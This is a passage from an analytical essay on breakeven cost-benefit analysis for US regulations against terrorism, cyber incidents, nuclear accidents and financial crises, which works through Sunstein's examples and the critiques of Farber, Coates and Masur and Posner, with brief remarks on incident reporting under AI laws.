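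### Breakeven values in real terrorism rules

The appendix lists 26 entries from 2009 to 2013, and four of them give a breakeven frequency for terrorist attacks.

| Rule | Yearly cost | Loss per attack | Attacks the rule must avert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port card readers, 2013 | $26.5 million | $3.47 billion | One every 130.9 years |
| Sales of ammonium nitrate, 2011 | $95.5 million | $1.35 billion | One every 14.1 years |
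| Security at aircraft repair stations, 2009 | Unclear | Not stated | One every 92 years |
| Air cargo screening, 2009 | About $270 million | About $700 million | One every 2.6 years |

*From Sunstein's appendix. The cost and loss for air cargo are calculated from its total of $1.9 billion, on the assumption that this covers ten years discounted at 7 percent.*

The appendix gives the cost of the repair station rule as $45,200 a year, but the 92-year figure can't be based on that cost. Multiplying the two gives a loss of $4.2 million, less than the $6 million the Department of Homeland Security was then using as the value of a single life. The $45,200 probably covers only paperwork. For what appears to be the same rule in 2013, the appendix lists a cost of $285 million a year, more than 6,000 times as much, and quotes the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) as saying it had not quantified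 the benefits. TSA had not quantified the benefits of security training for railroad and bus workers either.

In the passages that Sunstein reproduces, the agencies say that a rule would be worthwhile if it averted an attack every so many years. None estimates how often attacks would happen without the rule, or what share the rule would stop. Sunstein concedes that an agency with no more information than this is opting for precaution, relying on a hunch or simply stating its conclusion.

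### Port card readers

In 2013 the Coast Guard proposed that certain ports and vessels use electronic readers to check the Transportation Worker Identification Credential, an identity card that workers already needed to enter secure areas without an escort. The breakeven calculation, as Sunstein quotes it, divides the average loss by the yearly cost:

$3,468.7 million ÷ $26.5 million = 130.9 years

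The Coast Guard also expressed the result as a probability, saying the rule would be efficient if it lowered the likelihood of a successful attack "by more than 1 percent each year". The exact figure is 0.76 percentage points. Cutting a 5 percent yearly risk by 1 percent of its value would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points, about a fifteenth as much.

At a baseline risk of 5 percent a year, the card readers would have to stop 15 percent of attacks to break even. At 1 percent they would have to stop 76 percent, and below 0.76 percent even stopping every attack wouldn't be enough. The Coast Guard could have published these figures without revealing anything secret, since they follow from the two numbers it had already given.

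Because workers already had to carry the card, a card reader helps only when someone would otherwise have got in with an invalid or borrowed one. It does not stop an attacker who uses their own valid card or arrives by boat. Suppose that a fifth of plots against ports depend on an invalid or borrowed card, and that the readers catch nine in ten of those. The rule then stops 18 percent of attacks, and breaks even only if ports would otherwise suffer an attack of average severity at least every 24 years. Someone who sees "130.9 years" may well think the rule would break even if attacks were much rarer than that.

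The government had tested the readers in a pilot that began in August 2008 and was supposed to inform the rule. Two months after the proposal, Congress's auditors testified in GAO's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential* (2013) that the pilot's results were unreliable and that the security benefits should be reassessed. So the best available test of the readers gave little support to any estimate of their effectiveness.

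The final version, the Coast Guard's *Transportation Worker Identification Credential (TWIC)—Reader Requirements* (2016), required electronic checks at certain high-risk vessels and facilities from August 2018. It covered 525 facilities and let many of them keep their existing equipment, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Coast Guard Eases Final Rule on TWIC Readers*. The Coast Guard estimated the cost at about $150 million over ten years, while an industry association had put the cost of the original proposal at $370 million. If the loss from an attack stayed at $3.47 billion and the costs fell evenly over the decade, the rule would break even by averting one attack every 231 years at the lower cost, or one every 94 years at the higher. Settling the dispute about cost would hardly help anyone decide whether the rule was worthwhile, because nobody had shown that the readers would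 stop an attack in either period.

In 2020 the Coast Guard delayed the rule by three years for 370 of the 525 facilities. Those 370 all handled dangerous cargoes in bulk or received vessels carrying them. *TWIC—Reader Requirements; Second Delay of Effective Date* (2024) postponed the rule again for certain facilities. A delay saves money but also postpones the benefits, so it doesn't necessarily change whether the rule breaks even. But if an attack would do the most damage at facilities with bulk dangerous cargo, which seems likely, the facilities that got more time accounted for a disproportionate share of the benefits.

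Sunstein argues that stating a rule's assumptions openly encourages agencies to test them later. Here, the agencies eventually did. The Department of Homeland Security's *Results from the Assessment of the Risk Mitigation Value* (2020) gave Congress the results of an independent assessment of how much risk the card reduces. The Coast Guard's *Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center releases report* (2022) announced a risk model and a cost-benefit analysis of the reader rule, which the Coast Guard had commissioned from the RAND Corporation, a research organization. The announcement came nine years after the proposal and six years after the final rule. An agency that wants such evidence to influence its decision has to commission it much earlier.

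### How the choice of attack sets the threshold

Ammonium nitrate is a fertilizer that can also be made into a bomb, as it was in the 1995 attack on the Murrah federal building in Oklahoma City. When Homeland Security proposed restricting its sale in 2011, it used that bombing to estimate the loss from an attack. According to Sunstein's appendix, the department valued the 168 deaths at $6 million each, or about $1 billion, and added other direct costs, such as replacing the building, for a total of $1.35 billion. The rule would cost $95.5 million a year, so it would have to prevent one such bombing every 14.1 years to break even.

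The $95.5 million annual cost is the midpoint of a wide range. Homeland Security estimated that the rule would cost between $300 million and $1.04 billion over ten years, or $43 million to $148 million a year at a 7 percent discount rate. To break even, the rule had to prevent one bombing every 32 years at the low estimate or one every nine years at the high estimate.

One attack on the scale of Oklahoma City had happened in the 16 years before the proposal. If that was the true rate, the rule could not break even at the midpoint cost if it stopped every such attack. At the lowest cost, it had to stop half of them to break even. A single event is very weak evidence about a rate, which could easily be several times higher or lower, but it is a more useful starting point than no estimate.

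Attackers can also change their plans. Someone who can't buy ammonium nitrate may build a different bomb, so the rule's benefits include only the attacks that aren't replaced by others. If half of the bombers stopped by the rule went on to do equal damage by other means, the rule would have to block a fertilizer bombing every seven years to break even. Rules against accidents rarely have this problem, because no one is trying to cause the accident.

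The Coast Guard is part of Homeland Security, yet it valued the average port attack at 2.6 times the loss from the Oklahoma City bombing. With the Oklahoma City loss, the card readers would have to avert an attack every 51 years to break even, instead of every 131. With the port loss, the fertilizer rule would have to avert one every 36 years instead of every 14. There may be good reasons for the difference, since an attack on a port full of dangerous cargo could be worse than a truck bomb. But an agency that reports a single loss can make its threshold much easier or harder to meet just by choosing which loss to use. Reporting breakeven values for a small attack, an average one and a very large one would show how much the threshold depends on that choice.

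TSA's analysis of air cargo screening probably made the breakeven threshold too hard to meet. It considered four scenarios in which a bomb in the cargo hold destroys a passenger plane and kills everyone on board, and counted only the deaths, the plane and its cargo. When TSA revised the rule in 2011, it acknowledged leaving out indirect and macroeconomic effects. On direct losses alone, the rule would have to prevent one attack every 2.6 years to break even. Cargo bombs were not destroying American airliners that often, so the rule looks hard to justify on that basis. If such an attack would otherwise happen every 50 years and screening stopped half of the attempts, the rule would break even at a loss of about $27 billion per attack. Whether one destroyed airliner would cost the country that much depends mainly on how many people would stop flying, and for how long. TSA also included $203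 million for shipment delays, a kind of cost that estimates for AI rules usually omit.

Two rules can also get credit for stopping the same attack. The sales restrictions or the card reader might stop a truck carrying a fertilizer bomb into a port. If each would independently catch half of such plots, together they would catch three quarters, so the second rule adds only a quarter. Meeting all four thresholds in the table would also require the government to avert about one attack every two years, with no attack counted twice. Officials can use that total to test the claims together, as they can with rules against extinction.

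### Evidence that a rule works

Agencies have offered evidence of effectiveness more often for rules against accidents. In 2011 the Department of Transportation proposed a rule on loading and unloading tank trucks that carry hazardous materials. The rule would cost $3.5 million a year and, according to Sunstein's appendix, would break even if it prevented about 40 percent of the relevant incidents at affected companies. The department called 40 percent a reasonable assumption, citing published studies and expert judgment, and noted that it had counted only incidents caused by largely preventable human error.

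This is better than stating only a threshold. But the department assumed exactly the effectiveness the rule needed to break even, so by its own numbers the net benefit is about zero. An effectiveness estimate is more convincing when the analyst makes it before calculating the threshold. If the estimate had been 30 to 60 percent, the department could have said that the rule would probably pass the breakeven test.

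For a 2009 proposal on cockpit warning systems, aviation regulators looked at past accidents instead. The requirements would cost $7.7 million over 20 years and break even if they prevented ten serious injuries. The regulators found accidents that the requirements might have prevented, including a 1987 crash near Detroit that killed 154 people after a takeoff warning system failed to alert the crew. This method ties estimates of effectiveness to particular causes. But it tends to overstate a rule's effectiveness, because analysts know how each accident happened and can easily imagine the rule preventing it. It would help if the people judging which flights the rule would have changed didn't know the outcomes.

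Security agencies have fewer cases to review, and their best information may be classified. They have no record of attacks that never happened, and publishing a list of likely targets would help attackers. Sunstein adds that even when an agency can't decide a case on the evidence, breakeven analysis shows what it would need to know. These reasons justify using the method, but they don't excuse an agency from discussing effectiveness. Officials can test a card reader by sending people with invalid cards through the gate, and publish the average result without naming the ports. They can also show how the breakeven value changes with the loss, the baseline risk and the share of attacks stopped. If the baseline risk itself is secret, the agency can give its estimate to reviewers with clearance and publish how effective the rule would need to be at several possible levels of risk.

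### Rules that prevent harm through reports

The effectiveness of a rule that only requires information is even harder to estimate. In 2012 the Federal Railroad Administration proposed such a rule for the national inventory of places where roads cross railroad tracks. It would cost $1.52 million over 20 years and break even if crossing accidents fell by 0.015 percent, according to Sunstein's appendix. The agency said that better data would help it and the railroads spot trends and start safety projects. The 0.015 percent threshold covers only the cost of collecting the data, not the cost of those projects. If a trend in the data leads a railroad to install a $300,000 barrier, an analysis that credits the rule with the accidents avoided must also count the cost of the barrier.

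The same problem applies on a much larger scale to the cyber incident rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed in April 2024. The rule would require organizations in critical sectors such as energy, finance and health to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. It is the closest precedent for the incident reporting in frontier AI laws, because the benefit of a report comes from preventing or limiting the next incident rather than stopping the one it describes.

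The rule would cost the public and private sectors more than $2.6 billion through 2033, by CISA's estimate as reported in King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2024). In the Federal Register, CISA estimated that 316,244 organizations would have to comply and would send it 210,525 reports over the period. Dividing the cost by the reports gives a breakeven value for each one:

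$2.6 billion ÷ 210,525 = about $12,350 per report

The average report must therefore prevent at least $12,350 of damage. This slightly understates the damage each report must prevent, because about 63,000 of the reports would be updates on incidents CISA already knew about. Without the updates, the figure is about $17,700.

CISA's count of reports is a rough guess. For its main estimate, it assumed that 5 percent of covered organizations would report an incident each year, although the rate under the Defense Department's existing program was 0.725 percent. To forecast ransom payments, it extended a straight line through two years of FBI data (649 ransomware complaints in 2021 and 870 in 2022) to reach 3,301 complaints in 2033, and assumed that every victim pays. A straight line fits any two points, so the fit is no evidence that the trend will continue. CISA's low and high estimates of the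 total number of reports were 83,760 and 463,850.

Much of the cost doesn't depend on the number of reports. CISA expected about 13 million organizations to spend some time finding out that the rule didn't apply to them, and covered organizations would have to read the rule and preserve records. A narrower or clearer definition of who must report could therefore save a lot of money while losing few useful reports.

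A report prevents damage only if CISA receives it in time, recognizes a threat to others, and issues a warning that other organizations can use, and if those organizations then act on it before an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. If each of these four steps works half the time, one opportunity in 16 ends in an attack prevented. The rule costs an average of about $236 million a year over the 11 years that CISA analyzed, so to break even, reports would have to offer a chance to prevent about $3.8 billion of damage each year. The organizations that respond also have to pay for installing updates and shutting down vulnerable systems, which raises the threshold.

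Only reports that companies would not have sent without the mandate count toward its benefit. Some companies already report to CISA voluntarily or under another agency's rules, and CISA can issue warnings based on those reports without a new mandate. The added reports may be especially valuable if the companies sending them would otherwise have hidden the worst incidents. To encourage candor, the law bars courts from using the reports as evidence and, with some exceptions, bars governments from using them to regulate the company that sent them. These protections may make reports more useful as warnings, but they also weaken the pressure a report might put on a careless company.

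Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported that CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 10 November. Many commenters had asked CISA to cover fewer organizations, reduce the burden and align the rule with other federal reporting requirements. CISA also revised its voluntary reporting form to ask for more detail about attackers' methods, so that it could connect incidents that look unrelated. If that works, the mandatory rule may cost less than the proposal and each report may be more useful, and both changes would make it easier for the rule to break even.

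The incident reporting in California's and New York's AI laws depends on a similar chain of events but involves far fewer reports. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds in its AI reporting proposal. Officials could study every report from so small a group and phone all the other developers the same day. But they would be much less able to find patterns across incidents or measure whether the warnings had worked.

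### Nuclear accidents

NRC staff identify emergency preparedness, personnel requirements and safeguards (protection against theft and sabotage) as areas where they may be unable to quantify benefits within meaningful limits. They call breakeven analysis an important tool for such cases, but they also set conditions that the terrorism analyses would have had difficulty meeting. Staff should rely on unquantified benefits only after trying and failing to get useful data. If they recommend a rule whose monetized costs are well above its monetized benefits, they must explain in detail how the other benefits make up the difference.

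The staff's test of effectiveness at its extremes is most useful when evidence narrows the range. Suppose a training rule for reactor operators costs $10 million a year. A severe accident would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year across all the plants covered. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the rule must remove at least 10 percent of the risk to break even. If the agency estimates from simulator exercises that the training prevents 15 to 40 percent of such accidents, the rule passes across the whole range. If the estimate is 2 to 40 percent, the rule fails at the low end, and the agency needs better exercises before it can decide.

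The staff also discuss scoring systems, in which officials rate each option on several criteria, weight the ratings and combine them into a score from 0 to 100. Readers can substitute their own weights and see whether the ranking changes. But a score can't show whether a rule is worth its cost. If one option scores 70 and another scores 60, officials still don't know whether the ten extra points are worth $50 million. A breakeven value takes the cost into account, so officials only have to judge whether the missing benefit is likely to be at least that large.

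Some nuclear safety rules don't have to pass a breakeven test. When the NRC considers a requirement necessary for adequate protection of the public, the question under its guidelines is how to achieve that level of safety efficiently, not whether it is worth the cost. Breakeven analysis is therefore most relevant to improvements beyond that minimum. Legislators could make the same distinction for AI by setting a minimum level of safety in law and weighing costs only for stricter requirements.

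### Financial crises

In the hardest case that Sunstein works through, a rule against financial meltdowns costs between $300 million and $5 billion. Estimates of what a meltdown would cost run from $150 billion to $3 trillion or, for some analysts, $51 trillion. Sunstein says that projections of this kind are not unrealistic. They produce very different thresholds:

| Loss from a meltdown | Required cut if the rule costs $300 million | Required cut if the rule costs $5 billion |
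|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | 0.2 points | 3.3 points |
| $3 trillion | 0.01 points | 0.17 points |
| $51 trillion | 0.0006 points | 0.01 points |

*Percentage points, calculated from Sunstein's figures.*

The largest threshold is more than 5,000 times the smallest. If a meltdown has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and the rule costs $5 billion a year, the rule can't break even at the lowest loss estimate. It has to prevent about one meltdown in 12 if the loss is $3 trillion, and about one in 200 if the loss is $51 trillion. An agency that wanted the rule could use the $51 trillion estimate, while a bank that opposed it could use the lowest one.

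Sunstein mistakenly suggests that a rule that lowers the risk by 1 percent would pass even with the highest cost, $5 billion, and the lowest loss, $150 billion. A cut of 1 percentage point in the risk of that loss is worth only $1.5 billion. The required cut is 1 in 30, as he also says, and he acknowledges that this seems high for a single rule.

Some critics conclude that regulators who apply breakeven analysis to financial rules are only pretending to know things they don't. Sunstein accepts that this may be true of some rules, but he rejects the idea that regulators should therefore wait for proof before acting, since people reasonably buy insurance without knowing the exact odds of a fire. The comparison supports acting under uncertainty, but a financial regulator also has to show that the rule would help in a crisis, whereas a homeowner already knows that the policy will pay out.

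The regulator can also average the loss estimates, which is better than choosing one because the calculation calls for an average. Suppose it gives the $150 billion estimate a weight of 50 percent, the $3 trillion one 45 percent and the $51 trillion one 5 percent. The average loss is then about $4 trillion, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the estimate with the smallest weight. At that loss, a rule costing $5 billion a year must lower the yearly risk by about 0.13 points to break even. If the baseline risk is 2 percent, the rule has to prevent roughly one meltdown in 16. The regulator can compare that claim with the causes of past crises.

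## Judging whether the breakeven value is likely to be met

Once officials have calculated a breakeven value, they still have to judge whether the rule will meet it. Circular A-4 tells them to use "professional judgment" about benefits they can't quantify, but gives little advice on how. Sunstein suggests that they first look for a lower or upper bound on the benefit. If they have none, they should compare the benefit with harms that agencies have already priced. If no comparison helps, they should state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost and identify the missing facts.

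Farber (2014) replied in *Breaking Bad?* that these judgments are harder than they look and that the case for breakeven analysis is unproven.

### Looking for a bound

A bound can settle a case even if the agency has no good estimate. Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and would save between 60 and 250 lives. At $9 million each, 60 lives are worth $540 million, so the rule breaks even at the bottom of the range and the agency doesn't need a more precise estimate. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Sunstein 2015) pairs this example with one for an upper bound. A $2 billion rule targets an event that would cost at most $20 billion, so it needs at least a 1 in 10 chance of averting the event to break even. If officials are confident that the chance is lower, they can reject the rule.

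Farber objects that agencies use breakeven analysis because they are too uncertain to estimate the risk. Officials who can't estimate a risk may also be unable to put an upper limit on it.

After the BP oil spill in 2010, the Department of the Interior tightened its safety rules for deepwater drilling. It counted 4,123 deepwater wells and one catastrophic spill, and put the risk for each new well at 1 in 4,123. Masur and Eric Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, call this calculation questionable because it ignores how long the wells had operated and how they differed. One spill is also very little evidence. At 95 percent confidence, it is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 163,000. The spill had cost BP $42.2 billion by February 2013, so the expected loss per well is about $57 million at the higher risk and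 $260,000 at the lower. Many safety measures would cost an amount between these two figures, and for those the range is too wide to show whether the benefits would exceed the cost.

If a harm has never happened, the historical record can give an upper bound on its yearly risk but no lower bound above zero. After *n* years without the event, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*, provided the risk has stayed the same. Thirty years without the event therefore give an upper bound of about 10 percent. The $5 billion regulation against a $1 trillion crisis needs a baseline risk of at least 0.5 percent to break even, and ruling that out would take 600 years without a crisis. With a new technology, the risk is probably changing, which makes the upper bound unreliable too. Evidence for a lower bound has to come from other sources, such as near misses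 or tests.

Farber also gives psychological reasons to expect officials to set their bounds too low. People in a close-knit office tend toward groupthink, converging on one view and ignoring dissent. Each year without a disaster makes the danger look smaller. People discount losses even a short time away, and will often gamble on a large, uncertain loss rather than pay to avoid it. Farber lists disasters that agencies failed to anticipate, including attackers using airliners as weapons and a tsunami causing reactors to melt down. He expects the same biases at OIRA, which spends much of its time restraining agencies.

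Some biases instead make people overestimate risk. Farber mentions that people overrate the danger of flying because they can easily picture a crash, and an agency whose job is to prevent a disaster has its own reasons to think the disaster likely. His argument is a good reason to distrust the bounds, but a weaker reason to assume that they are always too low.

### Why "more likely than not" is the wrong test

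Farber points out that when there is a small chance of a very large harm, it is a mistake to ask whether the rule will probably reach its breakeven threshold.

Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and halves the expected loss from some kind of disaster. Officials think there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is low and a 10 percent chance that it is high.

| | Risk is low (90%) | Risk is high (10%) | Average |
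|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the rule | $0.4 billion | $40 billion | $4.36 billion |
| Expected loss with the rule | $0.2 billion | $20 billion | $2.18 billion |
| The same, plus the rule's cost | $1.2 billion | $21 billion | $3.18 billion |

*Invented figures.*

The rule has a 90 percent chance of producing a benefit of only $200 million, a fifth of its cost, but its average benefit is $2.18 billion, more than twice its cost. Officials who ask whether it will more likely than not break even will therefore reject it by mistake. They would make the same mistake if they dropped the high-risk case as implausible before starting the analysis, which is what Farber means by truncating the distribution too early. They should instead ask whether the chance that the risk is high is at least 4 percent, the level at which the rule breaks even.

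The test can also approve rules that cost more than their expected benefit. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and has a 60 percent chance of producing $1.2 billion in benefits and a 40 percent chance of producing none. Its benefits will probably exceed its cost, but its expected benefit is $720 million.

Sunstein partly answers this by letting agencies use expected values as their bounds. An expected value includes the tail, so breakeven analysis doesn't require the error. Still, an agency makes this error when it says its rule is "highly likely" to reach the threshold, as the agency in his prison rape example does. The error did little harm there because prison rape happens every day and officials can count it. For catastrophes, most of the benefit may be in the tail, so the error can reverse the decision.

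Including the tail raises the same problem as extinction risks, because supporters of a rule can always assume a tiny chance of something worse. Farber cites a sensible standard from federal rules on environmental impact statements, which told agencies to discuss catastrophic effects even if their probability was low, but only when the discussion had credible scientific support and was not based on "pure conjecture".

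### Comparing with harms that already have a price

Sunstein's second aid is to use the monetary values already assigned to similar harms. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) valued a nonfatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000, a case of chronic lung disease at $21,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. An agency with no value for another illness can ask which of these it most resembles. Sunstein also suggests using the value of a statistical life as an upper limit for nonfatal injuries.

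Sunstein tries this on the rear-view camera rule. He supposes that easier driving and parking are worth at least $30 per car and multiplies by 60,000 cars to get $180 million, which he says nearly closes the gap. The correct product is $1.8 million. However, the rule would have equipped roughly 4.3 million vehicles a year, which makes the benefit about $130 million. Sunstein then doubles the value of a young child's life to $18 million, citing research on what parents would pay, and this adds $45 million. The total of $175 million covers the smallest shortfall that the highway safety agency calculated, $161 million, but not the $202 million or $281 million for the cheapest equipment. His conclusion that the decision was reasonable may still be right, but these figures put the rule near the breakeven threshold, not safely above it.

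Farber thinks many such comparisons are meaningless. Sunstein says it would be hard to defend valuing a sea otter, or a modest improvement in water quality, as highly as a human life. Farber replies that the $9 million figure measures the extra pay workers want for small risks, whereas the value of an otter depends on tourism, ecology and how much people care about them. He likens the comparison to comparing "the weight of an apple with the color of an orange". A modest improvement in the quality of a large body of water could easily be worth more than $9 million to a fishery. The value of access for wheelchair users may depend on what the whole population thinks is fair, which wages for dangerous work can't measure.

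Changing the unit can also change the answer. Farber asks whether people would pay 25 cents, about the price of one cigarette, to keep a gallon of a nasty pollutant out of a lake. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, saying yes implies that preventing the pollution is worth about $11 million a year. Sunstein warns against the same trick, which he calls micro-disaggregation. Two dollars per bathroom visit sounds trivial, but it comes to $1,200 a year for an employee who makes 600 visits. He makes this mistake himself when he says that a rule costing every American $3 a day would cost over $3 billion a year, when the true figure is about $350 billion.

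Farber's objection is strong for wildlife and dignity but weak for illness, since people can compare asthma with a heart attack on much the same scale. The objection matters less for most catastrophes, where the hardest number to find is a probability. Knowing the monetary value of preventing a heart attack doesn't help estimate how likely a disaster is or whether a rule would stop it. The second aid is therefore of little use for catastrophes, even when the comparison is sound.

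### When only the conditions are left

Without bounds or comparisons, an agency may have little more than a hunch about whether the breakeven value will be met. Sunstein admits this can happen with rules against terrorism and financial crises. The agency can still publish what he calls a conditional justification, which states that the rule is worth its cost if certain conditions hold. Readers can then dispute whether they do. But the agency must still decide whether to issue the rule, and it can't do that from a list of conditions alone.

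For such cases, Sunstein borrows two ideas from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. The first, from her work with Sidney Morgenbesser, is "picking", which means selecting an option without a reason to prefer it, as a shopper does with identical cans of soup. The second is "opting", which means making a decision so large that it will change the values by which one would judge it. Sunstein suggests that governments sometimes opt when they make fundamental choices about their future without helpful numbers. He hopes that picking and opting are both rare in regulation, which "should not be a stab in the dark".

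Picking is a poor model for decisions about catastrophes. It makes sense when the options are about equally good, or when the stakes are too small to justify working out which is better. Ignorance about a catastrophe doesn't meet either condition, because one mistake may be far worse than the other. A better guide, which Sunstein mentions in a footnote and then sets aside, is whether the agency can reverse its decision once it knows more. A government can't undo a catastrophe, but it can repeal a rule that turns out to be useless, even though it can't recover what companies have already spent or products they have abandoned. This difference favors a temporary rule that produces evidence, if the rule is cheap and the evidence will arrive in time.

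Farber also worries that a threshold turns regulation into a yes-or-no question. When the Department of Justice proposed its prison rape standards, several commenters said that standards that met the threshold so easily should be stricter. The department refused, arguing that states might not fully adopt costlier standards, or might ignore them. Farber answers that a state that doesn't adopt a standard loses its benefits but also avoids its costs, and that the department had no evidence that states would ignore the standards entirely. An agency can avoid reducing the decision to yes or no by calculating a separate breakeven value for each increase in strictness, but the basic method doesn't require this.

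### The alternatives

Farber wants breakeven analysis to be compared with other ways of deciding, just as OMB expects an agency to compare its rule with alternatives. He notes that nobody has shown that the method leads to better decisions than officials' unaided judgment, either in experiments or by checking old rules against their thresholds. The Regulatory Review, for example, calls the 2015 food safety rule a successful use of breakeven analysis because the method suited the problem, but it doesn't report whether illness fell by the amount needed to break even.

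One alternative is expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists give their own probabilities. Including people from outside the agency should reduce groupthink. But the agency still has to combine the answers, which can reintroduce the tail error. Suppose ten experts estimate how much the $5 billion regulation would lower the risk of a $1 trillion crisis. Nine say 0.1 percentage points and one says 5 points. The median is 0.1, well below the breakeven value of 0.5, while the mean is 0.59, just above it. The result then depends on one person's estimate, so officials should find out what that person knows before relying on either number.

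Officials can also set a limit on danger instead of weighing costs. Under a safe minimum standard, they discard any option known to be dangerous, which suits cases where damage jumps suddenly at some unknown point, as when a fishery collapses. A related method caps the probability of a specified bad outcome. Both methods can stop officials from gradually trading away safety. But someone has to choose the cap, and it is of little use if nobody can estimate the probability.

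Farber also describes formal methods for choosing between conflicting theories of a risk. The simplest, known as α-maxmin, scores each option by a weighted average of its worst and best expected results. In the invented example above, the worst case is an expected loss of $40 billion without the rule and $21 billion with it, counting the rule's cost. The best case is $0.4 billion without the rule and $1.2 billion with it. If *w* is the weight on the worst case, the rule is the better choice when

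40*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*) > 21*w* + 1.2(1 − *w*)

which is true for any *w* above 4 percent. That matches the earlier threshold, but the 4 percent now measures how cautious officials want to be, not how likely they think the high risk is.

A more elaborate model, by the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, separates likelihood from caution. Officials calculate the expected loss under each theory, apply a function that gives bad results extra weight, and then average the results, weighting each theory by how likely it seems. If the function squares the losses, the rule in the example is worthwhile once the chance that the risk is high exceeds about 1 in 900, instead of 1 in 25. The evidence doesn't establish that officials should square the losses, so the choice of function could determine whether the rule appears worthwhile. Farber concedes that this sort of difficulty makes the model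 hard to apply.

These methods differ from breakeven analysis only when the plausible benefits range from below the threshold to above it, as they usually will for a catastrophe. Farber's best argument for the methods is that they require officials to write down the worst case.

Scenario analysis compares options without a formula. Planners describe several quite different futures, including some in which their assumptions fail, and consider how each option would perform. Circular A-4 recommends describing costs and benefits under plausible scenarios when experts can't agree on probabilities. Scenario analysis doesn't determine which option to choose, but it works well as a first step because an agency can calculate a breakeven value for each scenario.

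Finally, officials could leave the choice to people whom voters can remove. Congress often indicates how cautious to be. The prison rape law calls for a "zero-tolerance standard", and the Clean Air Act requires a margin of safety. Where the statute gives no direction, Farber would let the president's known philosophy decide, whether it favors caution or less government. He thinks a breakeven calculation can hide such a choice behind numbers. This is a fair criticism of an analysis that omits its assumptions. But elections don't correct the biases that Farber describes, and voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster.

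Neither Farber nor Sunstein can show that his preferred methods produce better decisions, and Farber says his own conclusions are tentative. In a 2022 post for Legal Planet, Farber adds that complex analysis takes staff time and delays rules, and that delay is a serious drawback when a rule would do a lot of good. Breakeven analysis does fairly well by that standard because it requires only a single division.

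### Whether financial rules are beyond calculation

Coates (2015), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation*, doubts that numbers can guide such decisions. He studied six financial rules, including the Basel III capital requirements for banks and the Volcker Rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. In the working-paper version, he concludes that precise and reliable quantified analysis of these rules "remains unfeasible". He would rely more on regulators' expert judgment and opposes having courts enforce quantification.

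Sunstein replies that the difficulty varies from rule to rule, and that agencies already handle much guesswork in other areas. To analyze a fuel economy standard, they must predict technology, car sales and how much more people will drive when driving costs less. Environmental regulators in the 1970s also found cost-benefit analysis daunting. He says financial regulators can usually calculate a breakeven value even when a full analysis is impossible.

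Sunstein reuses his meltdown example with a top cost of $2 billion instead of $5 billion. At that cost and the lowest loss, $150 billion, the rule must cut the chance of a meltdown by 1 in 75, or about 1.3 percentage points, so the 1 percent cut he suggests is again too small. Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, whom Sunstein cites, would put the cost of a crisis at $1 trillion to $2 trillion, which lowers the required cut to between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points.

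In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulations* (2015), Posner and Weyl accuse Coates of confusing whether to do the analysis with how uncertain its inputs are. They think the uncertainty is a reason to do more research. That is reasonable for the cost of a crisis, which economists can study using past crises. More research is less likely to show how much a particular rule lowers the risk, because banks adapt to each new rule and crises are rare.

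Sunstein considers what regulators could do if even breakeven analysis failed. He again rejects waiting for proof of net benefits. He also rejects taking precautions against every risk, because precautions create risks too. For example, phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer can deprive people with asthma of certain medicines. He has more sympathy for the maximin principle, under which officials try to avoid the worst possible outcome. But he objects that countless expensive measures might each reduce the chance of a catastrophe very slightly, and maximin gives officials no reason to stop adding them.

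Sunstein criticizes professional judgment most strongly, calling it a "black box" that may conceal politics or bias. He compares it to the baseball scouts in Michael Lewis's book *Moneyball*, whose instincts did worse than statistics. The analogy suits rules on common harms better than rules on catastrophes. Baseball statisticians had records of thousands of games, and environmental regulators have had data on pollution and illness since the 1970s. Nobody has comparable data on financial meltdowns, so Coates is right that calculations about them will contain a great deal of judgment. Part of Sunstein's reply still holds, because judgment is easier to challenge when officials write it down as a number.

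### Publishing a best guess

Masur and Posner go further and want agencies to give a specific estimate of every important cost and benefit, even if it is a guess, and to say how confident they are in it. An agency that adopts a rule must already believe, at least implicitly, that the benefit is large enough. It should state that belief so that others can test it.

A study of all 106 major rules that agencies issued from 2010 to 2013 found that the agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. They attributed the gaps to missing data or similar problems for 77 rules, and said that an effect was unquantifiable in principle for only nine. They almost never offered a best guess. The Department of the Interior, for example, didn't estimate how much its drilling rule would lower the risk of a spill, although it knew of a Canadian study of similar measures. It didn't even estimate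 what preventing a spill would be worth.

Some economists count an unpriced benefit as zero. Robert Hahn did this for dozens of the 136 rules he assessed, including one that required oil tankers to have double hulls. He argued that any other number would be arbitrary, and that a zero gives agencies a reason to do better. Masur and Posner reply that zero is the most arbitrary choice, because it is the one number everyone knows is wrong. The dispute has resurfaced at the EPA, which has changed how it treats the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Counting the Benefits of Clean Air Regulations*, the agency's reason was that its old estimates gave "a false sense of precision". Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis?* (2026) objects that the agency could have published a range instead of eliminating the benefits from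 the analysis.

Masur and Posner call the breakeven calculation "idle", because an agency with a best guess can simply compare benefits and costs. Their own example suggests otherwise. A factory exposes 100 workers to a chemical that causes cancer in rats, and masks would cost $1 million. An experienced official guesses that each worker has a 1 percent chance of dying of cancer as a result, and that half of them will get ten headaches a year, worth $20 each to avoid:

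(100 × 1% × $6 million) + (50 × 10 × $20) = $6,010,000

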